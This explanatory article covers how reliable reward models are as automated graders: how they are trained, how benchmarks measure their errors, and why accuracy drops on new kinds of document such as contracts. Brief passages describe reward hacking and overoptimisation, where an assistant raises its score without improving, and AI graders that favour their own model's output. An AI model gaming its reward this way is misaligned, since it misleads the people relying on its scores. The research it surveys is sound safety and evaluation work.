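# How reliable reward models are as automated graders outside the preference data they were trained on

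## How a reward model is trained and used as a grader

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for the kind of response people tend to prefer. It is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person has marked as better. Developers of chat assistants built reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this training method, an assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model scores the answers in place of people because a training run can need a hundred thousand scores or more, which is more than people can supply.

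A reward model can also serve as a grader, meaning any automated system that scores a response or document. It will score a legal memo or a privacy policy just as it scores a chat reply, but nobody can tell from the score whether the annotators whose choices trained the model ever saw that kind of text. How far the score can be trusted depends on what the annotators saw and how their choices were turned into a number.

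### From one choice to a score

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA collected preference pairs. They took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and had two different models, out of a pool of 17, respond to each. Three to five annotators then compared the responses independently. Each annotator chose one of six ratings, from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better) with no zero, or declared neither response valid. Annotators also wrote a sentence or two justifying their choice. They could use a search engine but not a language model.

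Suppose four annotators enter −2, −2, −1 and +3. The procedure keeps the three entries that agree most, so it drops the +3. If the remaining three had still differed by more than two points, the researchers would have discarded the pair. Here they average −1.67, which rounds to −2, so Response 1 is preferred. An average that rounds to zero counts as a tie, and the researchers exclude ties from training. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement among annotators (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but they credit part of it to this filtering. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure is less filtered and comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, an early and influential use of RLHF.

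Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open chat model, and added a layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. The model processes each response in the pair separately, together with the prompt.

What ties the two numbers to the human choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the derivation. Every item has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into

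P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A score difference of 0 means a 50% chance that people prefer A, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose annotators preferred Response 1, but the untrained model gives it a score of 0.4 and gives Response 2 a score of 1.4. With a difference of −1, the model assigns a 27% probability to the annotators' choice, and the loss is 1.31. Training pushes the first score up and the second down. The loss would be 0.69 if the scores were equal and 0.13 if Response 1 were ahead by two points. The strength of the push equals one minus the probability the model assigns to the annotators' choice. It is 0.88 for a pair the model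 has wrong by two points and 0.12 for a pair it has right by two, so mistakes dominate the training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The plain loss uses only the direction of a preference, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same. Wang and colleagues used a scaled variant that gives strong preferences more weight. With either loss, training is short because reward models overfit their pairs quickly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a later reward model, with 72 billion parameters, did worse when trained for more than a single pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the model overfitted within one pass. Processing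 all the pairs from a prompt together prevented this.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A score of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, even though someone grading a single document has only that score. Training also doesn't determine how scores on different prompts compare. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged zero, but this only sets the zero point. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

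### Kinds of grader

The model just described is a scalar reward model, the default meaning of "reward model". Three other constructions do similar work.

| Grader | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | A prompt and one response | One number, without reasons |
| Implicit reward model | A prompt and one response, read by two language models | One number, from the probabilities that the two models give the response |
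| Fine-tuned judge | A prompt, one or more responses, usually written guidelines | A written analysis, then grades or a ranking |
| Prompted AI judge | Whatever its user puts in the prompt: instructions, the response, perhaps a reference answer | A verdict in the format that the user requests |

An implicit reward model needs no added layer, because its score comes from a language model's own probabilities. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define the score as β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Here π(y|x) is the probability that the language model gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref is usually the same model before preference training, and β is a fixed positive constant. A response scores 2.3β if training made it ten times as probable, and −0.69β if training made it half as probable. An implicit reward model can be trained on the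 same preference pairs and with the same loss as a scalar reward model. But in experiments with six small models, Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models depend more on the exact words of a response, and usually lose more accuracy when it is paraphrased or translated. This weakness does not seem to come from having to write good answers as well as grade them. In a test on a graph puzzle, which asks for a closed route that visits every point once, the implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time but never wrote a valid one.

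A fine-tuned judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Wang and colleagues trained one on their preference data by reinforcement learning, with a penalty that grew with the distance between its grades and the human ones. Their first attempt, which started from an ordinary chat model, scored only 53.4% on JudgeBench, a test of telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Starting from a model trained in step-by-step reasoning raised the score to 75.1%, compared with 73.7% for their best scalar reward model, and averaging 32 verdicts raised it to 78.6%. The judge needs far more computation, because it may write hundreds of tokens (words or word fragments) per grade, while a scalar reward model uses the equivalent of one. Wang and colleagues put the difference at more than a hundredfold for a single verdict. That is too much computation for a point or two of accuracy in a long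 training run, but it may be well worth it for grading a few hundred contracts.

Fine-tuning is optional, since a general model can also grade on request. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers, shows the usual arrangement. The developer writes instructions, inserts a reference answer and the model's output, and sets a permitted range for the score. The judge returns a list of reasoning steps and a number. The software clips numbers outside the range to its nearest limit and turns any non-numeric reply into 0, so the score doesn't distinguish a formatting failure from a bad answer. OpenAI is retiring this product, but the arrangement does not depend on any one company's product. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the evaluation platform shuts down on 30 November 2026, and no customers will be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

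With an AI judge, whether prompted or fine-tuned, the user can write the grading criterion into the prompt and change it for each task. A user can also include a criterion, such as a regulation, in the prompt given to a scalar reward model. But that model was trained only to predict which of two responses people preferred, so its score is still an estimate of human preference.

### Four uses

The simplest use of a grader is to score a finished response or document so that someone can act on the score. A developer can also use a grader to filter data, scoring a large collection of examples and keeping those above some threshold to train another model. In both cases the texts were produced without regard to the grader. Its errors still do damage, but nobody has searched for texts that cause them.

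Best-of-n selection is a form of search in which a model writes n responses to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If one response in fifty earns an undeserved high score, a user who samples once will seldom see it, but a user who samples a hundred times and keeps the top scorer will see it often. Reinforcement learning goes further because it changes the model that writes the responses. The textbook by Lambert gives the standard objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point to increase the reward. Both methods put optimisation pressure on the grader because they select or train outputs for a high score. With enough pressure, the score can keep rising while real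 quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

In practice, filtering or evaluating with a reward model can overlap with optimizing against it. Some developers filter by generating several responses per prompt and training on the highest-scoring ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this rejection sampling, and it amounts to best-of-n selection followed by training. Evaluation can also involve mild optimization against the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used reward-model scores to choose among versions of their model. Two of them also spent an hour each looking for the opening text that would make an older model score highest, and the older model with the higher-scoring text became a baseline in their study.

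Scalar reward models are still used alongside more accurate judges because reinforcement learning requires scoring so many responses. In the main run by Wang and colleagues, with 64 prompts per step and four responses per prompt, the reward model had scored about 110,000 responses by the checkpoint they kept. That run raised the assistant's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. A second reward model, trained on the multilingual part of the data, had beaten the first on one of two accuracy tests and lost on the other, but it raised the same assistant's score only to 69.8. The two runs used different prompts and lengths, so the comparison is loose, but the second model's better result on one accuracy test did not lead to a larger improvement in the assistant.

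### What "outside the distribution" means

A reward model learns from a preference distribution made up of prompts, responses, annotators, and the instructions the annotators followed. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same list, but they group annotators and instructions as an annotation protocol and add accidental patterns in the dataset. A grading task is outside the distribution if it differs from the training data in at least one of these parts. A test set held back from the training data is therefore inside the distribution. A second dataset counts as outside even if it has the same broad aim, such as helpfulness, and Le and colleagues treat it as outside in their tests.

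The instructions given to annotators are the easiest part to overlook, because they don't appear in the text of the pairs. Wang and colleagues told annotators of computer code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained on those pairs alone scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, barely above chance, and the researchers suspect this is because the test rewards only correctness. The criterion can also change within one project. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the final models, "since this is what we really care about".

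Suppose a lawyer wants a model to check a contract under which a company gives its staff records to a payroll provider. The contract must contain the terms listed in Article 28 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Prompts of this kind were rare in the data behind InstructGPT, where answering questions from a supplied text and extracting information from one together made up 4.5% of prompts, compared with 45.6% for generating text and 11.2% for brainstorming. In the NVIDIA data, annotators were told to flag any request for legal advice and leave it unrated.

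The document to be graded is also far from the training data. Responses in the NVIDIA set average about 1,700 characters, roughly a page, and all come from chat models of 2024. The project did not rate prompts that called for more than 2,000 words, and training sequences stopped at 4,096 tokens, or some 3,000 English words. A long contract exceeds that limit even without the regulation. The project asked for annotators with a relevant degree for science subjects and work experience for programming, but it had no pool of lawyers.

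The largest difference between the preference data and the payroll contract is the criterion. The guidelines of Wang and colleagues include a question about who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first because it gets the main point right, and the overall impact of errors matters more than their number. That is sensible for chat, but each required term in the payroll contract must be met separately. If the contract lacks the right of audit that Article 28 requires, no quality elsewhere makes up for it. The contract is also not judged against another draft, and it could be better than every alternative and still fail. Annotators could record an absolute failure only by choosing the option that neither response was valid,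 and the researchers removed every pair for which even one annotator had chosen it.

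## How a grader's errors are measured

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Guessing earns 50%. Because any test uses a limited number of pairs, the result is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of pairs. At 80% accuracy the interval is about ±8 points on 100 pairs and ±2.5 points on 1,000. LegalRewardBench and LRB, two sets of legal preference pairs from 2026, hold 1,331 and 1,220 pairs, which gives about ±2 points. A company that labels 100 pairs of its own contracts and measures 80% knows only that the grader's accuracy on such pairs probably lies between 72% and 88%.

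The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but researchers often make several pairs from one prompt. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, splits each four-response item of a benchmark into three pairs. A grader that underrates the correct response will probably get all three wrong, so the true interval is wider than the formula gives. The interval also accounts only for chance in which pairs were sampled, so a test on ten thousand chat pairs would measure accuracy on chat very precisely but wouldn't provide an estimate for contracts.

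When two graders judge the same pairs, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the pairs where they disagree. Suppose one scores 82% and the other 80% on 1,000 pairs. If they disagree on 100 pairs and the first is right on 60 of those, its lead is 2 points, with a margin of error of 2 points. If they disagree on 300 and the first is right on 160, the lead is still 2 points but the margin of error is 3.4, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

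### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models, which consists of preference pairs. It has 2,985 prompts across four tasks (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Some pairs contain two programs, one of which has a bug, and some safety pairs test for both needless and missing refusals.

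*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, and leading models score 20 or more points lower on it. Most of its 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the grader must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score about 25%. The table shows the results of the top-scoring model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with intervals calculated using the formula above.

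| Domain | Prompts | What the correct response does | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6% (±3) |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% (±7) |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 77.6% (±6) |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as it should | 96.7% (±2) |
| Focus | 495 | Stays on the topic of the question | 98.4% (±1) |
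| Ties | 102 | (several correct responses; scored differently) | 81.2 |

Of the six domains, precise instruction following is the most like checking a document against a rule, because a program can verify whether a response meets the constraint. This is also the leading models' weakest domain. The top model is more than four points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro there, but with only 160 prompts, that lead could be chance. The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so strong results on staying on topic can hide weak results on constraints.

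### Tests aimed at generalisation

Both benchmarks are fixed and public, so developers can tune their models to them, deliberately or not. In a sign of this, Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions were less closely correlated for other developers' models than for models the team had trained itself.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, compare reward models on the response pairs where they disagree most, rather than on a fixed test set. Their method, PMDC, relies on disagreements because only these separate two graders. They rewrote prompts from six existing benchmarks into more complex variants, sampled 1,000 of them, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored every response, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run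 from 0 to 1. If one reward model scores response A 0.6 higher than response B, and another scores B 0.3 higher than A, their discrepancy on that pair is 0.9. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, PMDC keeps the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancy. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decides which response in each pair is better, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the reward models' wins into a ranking. This takes 450 judgements, compared with 10,000 to label every pair.

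Although the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave unstable rankings, this ranking barely changed over five repetitions with new prompts and responses. It differed sharply from the ranking on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6% of its pairs, and the top model on RewardBench 2 came last with 24.9%. The 24.9% does not estimate ordinary accuracy, because these are pairs on which two reward models prefer opposite responses. One of the two must be wrong on each pair, so the average over all ten models is close to 50% however good they are.

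Some of the reshuffling may reflect differences in taste. In one published example, the question is what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses correctly debunk the myth of mass suicide, but a Skywork model preferred the shorter one, while the judge preferred the fuller one. Luo and colleagues count this as length bias in the reward model, but acknowledge that the judge may have stylistic biases too, although on 200 of the pairs it matched the majority vote of three researchers 94.5% of the time.

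*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) varies the criterion instead. For each of 1,097 starting prompts, language models wrote four responses that differ in style, for example in formality, length and technicality. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each of which makes a different response the right one. In an item about the definition of armed robbery, the terse, formal response is right when the prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and the chatty one is right when the request is for a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether rewording the request changes the ranking.

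The best reward model reached 70% pairwise accuracy. It picked the right response out of four 49% of the time, about the same as the best prompted AI judge. Its ranking of the four responses stayed the same across all three wordings in 58% of cases. That AI judge, a general model with 235 billion parameters that ranked all four responses at once, kept the same ranking in 16% of cases. Users therefore can't assume that a grader will apply a criterion written into the prompt, or that it will apply it the same way when the wording changes. RMGAP is limited because language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and the criteria concern only style.

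Four reward models appear in all three tests:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | PMDC (agreement with judge) | RMGAP (pairwise accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 24.9% | 68.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 37.6% | 70.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 49.9% | 67.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 44.1% | 64.7% |

PMDC ranks reward models in nearly the reverse order of RewardBench 2, while RMGAP roughly keeps that order. Both are meant to measure generalisation, but PMDC tests unusual pairs under a general standard of quality, while RMGAP changes the standard. A good result on either is weak evidence that a reward model will cope with another kind of change, such as a move from chat to contracts.

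### The human ceiling

A grader's accuracy on human preferences should also be compared with how often people agree with each other. Lai and colleagues tested a range of AI judges on PPE-Preference, a set of pairs labelled by human preference, and all of them scored between 60% and 70%. The same judges scored between 82% and 94% on pairs from RewardBench 2, where one response is objectively correct. Disagreement among the people who supplied the preferences probably explains part of the gap, because no grader can match every label when some of them conflict.

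*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured this ceiling for professional work, using OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared deliverables without being told whether a person or a model had produced them, and a typical comparison took over an hour. OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. Two verdicts score 1 for agreement if they match, 0.5 if only one is a tie, and 0 if they favor opposite deliverables. On this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the grader and experts and 70.8% among experts.

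The five-point gap can understate how much less accurate the grader is than the experts, because two experts who both make mistakes agree less often with each other than either would with a perfect grader. Suppose there are no ties, each expert picks the truly better deliverable with probability q, and errors are independent. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 70.8% when q is about 82%. A perfect grader would agree with a single expert 82% of the time, and a grader that agrees 65.7% of the time would be right about 74% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since some comparisons are hard for everyone, so these figures only illustrate why agreement between people is a reference point, not a strict upper limit.

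Patwardhan and colleagues break agreement down by the model that produced the deliverable. They give no separate figures for lawyers or compliance officers, and such figures would be very imprecise because the public set has only five tasks per occupation. The grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favor their own output. The averages leave out 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the grader could not handle reliably.

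### Two error rates for pass and fail

Compliance work usually needs a verdict on one document, for which a single accuracy figure is misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are non-compliant, and a grader catches 80% of them (its detection rate, or sensitivity) but wrongly flags 10% of the compliant ones (its false-alarm rate, or one minus its specificity).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
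| Non-compliant | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Compliant | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The grader is right on 890 documents, or 89%. A grader that passed everything would be right on 90% but catch no violations. Of the 170 flagged documents, only 80 (47%) are non-compliant. If half of the documents were non-compliant, 89% of the flags would be correct at the same two error rates. The share of flags that are correct therefore depends on how common violations are, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

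The share of flagged documents, 17%, also overstates the share of violations, but the two rates allow a correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from an identity:

flagged share = detection rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

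In the example, the formula gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%, which is the true rate. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It corrects only the total and doesn't show which 90 of the 170 flags are false.

The detection rate and false-alarm rate have to be estimated from documents that people have labelled, and violations are scarce. A random sample of 100 documents would contain about ten violations, too few to estimate a detection rate of 80% to within 20 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore proposes a way to divide the labelling between the two classes that narrows the final confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, the detection rate minus the false-alarm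 rate, is small. With a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one point in the flagged share changes the corrected estimate by ten points.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to an AI judge that decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In the labelled sample, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these two rates to correct its counts over the full set of 65,704 pairs. To obtain intervals, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers and the two rates at random within their uncertainty. They state that the correction assumes both rates are the same across the full set.

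Distribution shift breaks that assumption. If a new type of document cuts the detection rate in the example from 80% to 60% and nothing else changes, the grader flags 60 violations and 90 compliant documents, 15% of the total. The old correction then gives (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 7.1%, although the true share is still 10%. If instead the false-alarm rate doubles to 20%, the grader flags 26% and the old correction gives 22.9%. No statistic computed from the flags alone can distinguish these cases from a real change in compliance, so the correction requires labels from the new type of document.

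Such a shift can occur even within the same task when a different system writes the documents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that one labelled set can be used to grade several models only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. The weaker agreement on OpenAI models in GDPval is a reason to doubt that the error rates are the same.

### Calibration

A grader is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a reward model scores one response one point higher than another, the Bradley–Terry model implies a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Researchers can check this by collecting many pairs whose scores differ by about one point and counting how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. If they did so only 60% of the time, the reward model is overconfident on those pairs.

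Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure calibration. Tripling every score keeps the responses in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change, but a predicted 73% chance that one response is preferred to another becomes 95%. Calibration matters when a score decides what happens next, such as when a firm sends only doubtful documents to a lawyer. A cut-off that sends the right share of chat answers for review could send far too few contracts.

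The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that scores "red" far above "green" has learned an arbitrary preference, and in training it would push an assistant towards one answer. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B averages 75.5 over the six domains but scores 67.4 on Ties, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, with nearly the same average, scores 88.3. Ties checks the relative size of score gaps. It doesn't establish whether predictions made with 73% confidence are right 73% of the time, especially on a new kind of document.

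### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness

The evidence for best-of-n selection is encouraging. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, covering maths, code, factual questions and instruction following. The correlation between a model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. It was lower on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit constraints, and on one set of factual questions.

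The link between benchmark scores and results is weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model with 17 different reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced assistants of similar quality, and some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had been built on a different base model from the assistant or trained on different prompts, produced much worse ones. Malik and colleagues also cite work by Razin and others on how the spread of a reward model's scores affects training separately from its accuracy. If all of an assistant's answers receive nearly the same score, the scores give training little signal even when they rank the answers correctly.

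*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.87, since a benchmark can separate good models from poor ones and still fail to rank the best correctly. *Nemotron-Cascade* found RewardBench useful overall but treated vulnerability to reward hacking as more decisive. Reward hacking occurs when an assistant learns to raise its score without improving. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly in best-of-n, but two of them quickly degraded the assistant during PPO. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well reward models' rankings on three benchmarks of individual users' preferences matched the models' rankings in use. The best benchmark had a rank correlation of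 only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO.

Lai and colleagues argue that an AI judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives its bulleted list as the reason. An assistant trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists. The researchers compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than a point. On one of these benchmarks, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's. The reward rose steadily in training with either judge, but the assistant trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

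Across all the judges Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting assistant. When a verdict counted only if its reason was also right, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from only a handful of judges, so a single collapsed run can dominate the result. On two of the three benchmarks, the judges' accuracies were also within four points of one another, and a range that narrow is enough to keep a correlation low. On RewardBench 2, the accuracies spanned nine points, but the correlation was still only 0.38. Lai and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, both to write the reference explanations and to assess whether the judges' reasons matched them, although they checked its assessments against human annotators.

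Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model and prompts, since that reward model itself may not suit the assistant they want to train.

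## Why accuracy falls on new kinds of document

Distribution shift can occur in the documents, the responses or the criterion given to a reward model. The payroll contract example described earlier can combine all three, with a contract in the prompt, an answer from a law firm instead of a chat model, and Article 28 as the criterion.

The remedy depends on which of the three shifts has occurred. When only the documents or the responses change, annotators would still prefer the better response, but the reward model fails to recognise it. More preference pairs of the new kind can help. When the criterion changes from preference to compliance, even a model that predicted human preference perfectly would be wrong wherever the two disagree, so more pairs labelled by preference would not help. LeVine and colleagues reported in 2023 that reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and lose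 more on unfamiliar responses. Later studies have investigated why.

### How a reward model comes to rely on shortcuts

In most preference data, several features of a response predict the annotators' choice. The preferred response tends to be more accurate, but it may also be longer, more neatly formatted, or written by a stronger chat model. Relying on any of these features lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, and length is much easier to detect than a legal error. A feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it is called a shortcut.

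A shortcut can also keep a reward model from learning anything better. Suppose the model scores the longer response two points higher because of its length alone. If annotators also preferred that response, the gradient on the score difference has a size of only 0.12, so training does little to teach the model what made the response good. The gradient rises to 0.88 for pairs where annotators preferred the shorter response. If those pairs are rare, the model can lower its loss by memorising them and still apply the length rule to everything else.

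A feature that predicts the preferred response in the training data can fail to predict it in other data. Le and colleagues counted how often the preferred response is the longer one in six preference datasets. The share is 59% in Anthropic Helpful, where annotators chose the more helpful reply, and 34% in RAIL, which applies criteria for responsible AI. A grader that always picked the longer response would score above chance on the first dataset and well below it on the second.

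Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts and memorised exceptions in two sets of human preferences, PRISM and Community. They trained the same small reward model (one billion parameters) 25 times on different subsets of the data. Each pair of responses was in the training data for 20 runs and held out of the other five. A pair's counterfactual memorisation is the average probability that the model gives to the human choice over the runs that included the pair, minus the average over the runs that did not. If those averages are 95% and 35%, the value is 0.60, and the model gets the pair right only because it has seen it. They then used other language models to annotate every response for 84 features, such as length, politeness and emotion, and tested which differences between responses predicted memorisation.

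As the argument above suggests, the reward models generalised to unseen pairs when the preferred response was longer or more complex, but had to memorise the pairs when it was not. In PRISM, the preferred responses in the most heavily memorised pairs were short, some only a single word. The models also generalised when the preferred response did what the user asked, but had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal. This is a disadvantage in grading compliance work, where the right answer may be a short "no".

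The reward models also learned to recognise which chat model wrote a response. PRISM contains responses from 21 chat models, and the chat model's identity was among the strongest predictors of memorisation. The reward models were never given the names, so they must have picked up each chat model's style. They favoured the chat models that people favoured, so style was a useful cue within PRISM. They did worse when both responses came from the same chat model, which removed the cue. A contract drafted by a law firm has none of these 21 styles, so the cue can't help a reward model grade it and might mislead it.

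In Community, one chat model writes all the responses to a prompt, and the artefact came from how the dataset's creators recruited annotators. The reward models memorised the preferences of people from a second recruitment wave, added to include more people with less education. In both datasets, the models also memorised pairs where people strongly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, because a good reward model would get obvious cases right with a general rule and memorise only the hard ones. But the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, even after the model ranks the pair correctly, so training pushes the model to keep fitting easy pairs.

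These findings are associations, as the researchers did not edit responses to test whether a feature causes the errors. The measured features explain between a third and two-thirds of the variation among pairs, and the estimate for any single pair is noisy because it comes from five held-out runs. Repeating the study on a smaller scale with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

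Length can sometimes be a valid sign of quality, however. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on the side effects of correcting one bias at a time, cites evidence that longer answers score higher partly because they can contain more information. It also cites a finding that an uncorrected reward model's score stops rising much beyond about 100 tokens. A correction that removed every effect of length would therefore discard some valid information about chat answers. Length is a much weaker guide for contracts, because a thirty-page agreement can still lack a legally required term.

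### From one preference dataset to another

Le and colleagues measured how much accuracy reward models lose when they are trained on one dataset and tested on another with the same broad aim. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on the original labels of one helpfulness dataset and tested on all three. HelpSteer3 is the NVIDIA data described earlier.

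| Trained on | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Accuracies are best compared within a column, because some test sets are harder than others. On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 scores almost 12 points lower than the model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. The test has 2,332 pairs, which gives each figure an interval of about ±2 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Both datasets are about helpfulness, but preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The labels also differ, with HelpSteer3 using graded ratings from several people, Anthropic Helpful using a choice between two replies, and UltraFeedback using ratings from GPT-4.

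A new dataset doesn't always lower accuracy. PKU-SafeRLHF is a harmlessness dataset that contrasts safer responses with less safe ones. Llama scored 89.3% on it after training on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, but 96.5% after training on RAIL. Training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points across all 24 moves between datasets, which included both Llama and a second model family, Qwen. The average drop, calculated from the published accuracies, was about 8 points for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness.

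The main subject of the study is a harder arrangement, called weak-to-strong generalisation. A small model, the teacher, learns from the original labels on half of the training data. It then labels the other half, and a larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The arrangement is a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise systems that are more capable than they are. Le and colleagues use three measures of success:

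- raw gain = student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy, on the dataset used for training
- transfer gain = student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy, on another dataset
- net transfer = transfer gain − any shortfall against the teacher on the dataset used for training

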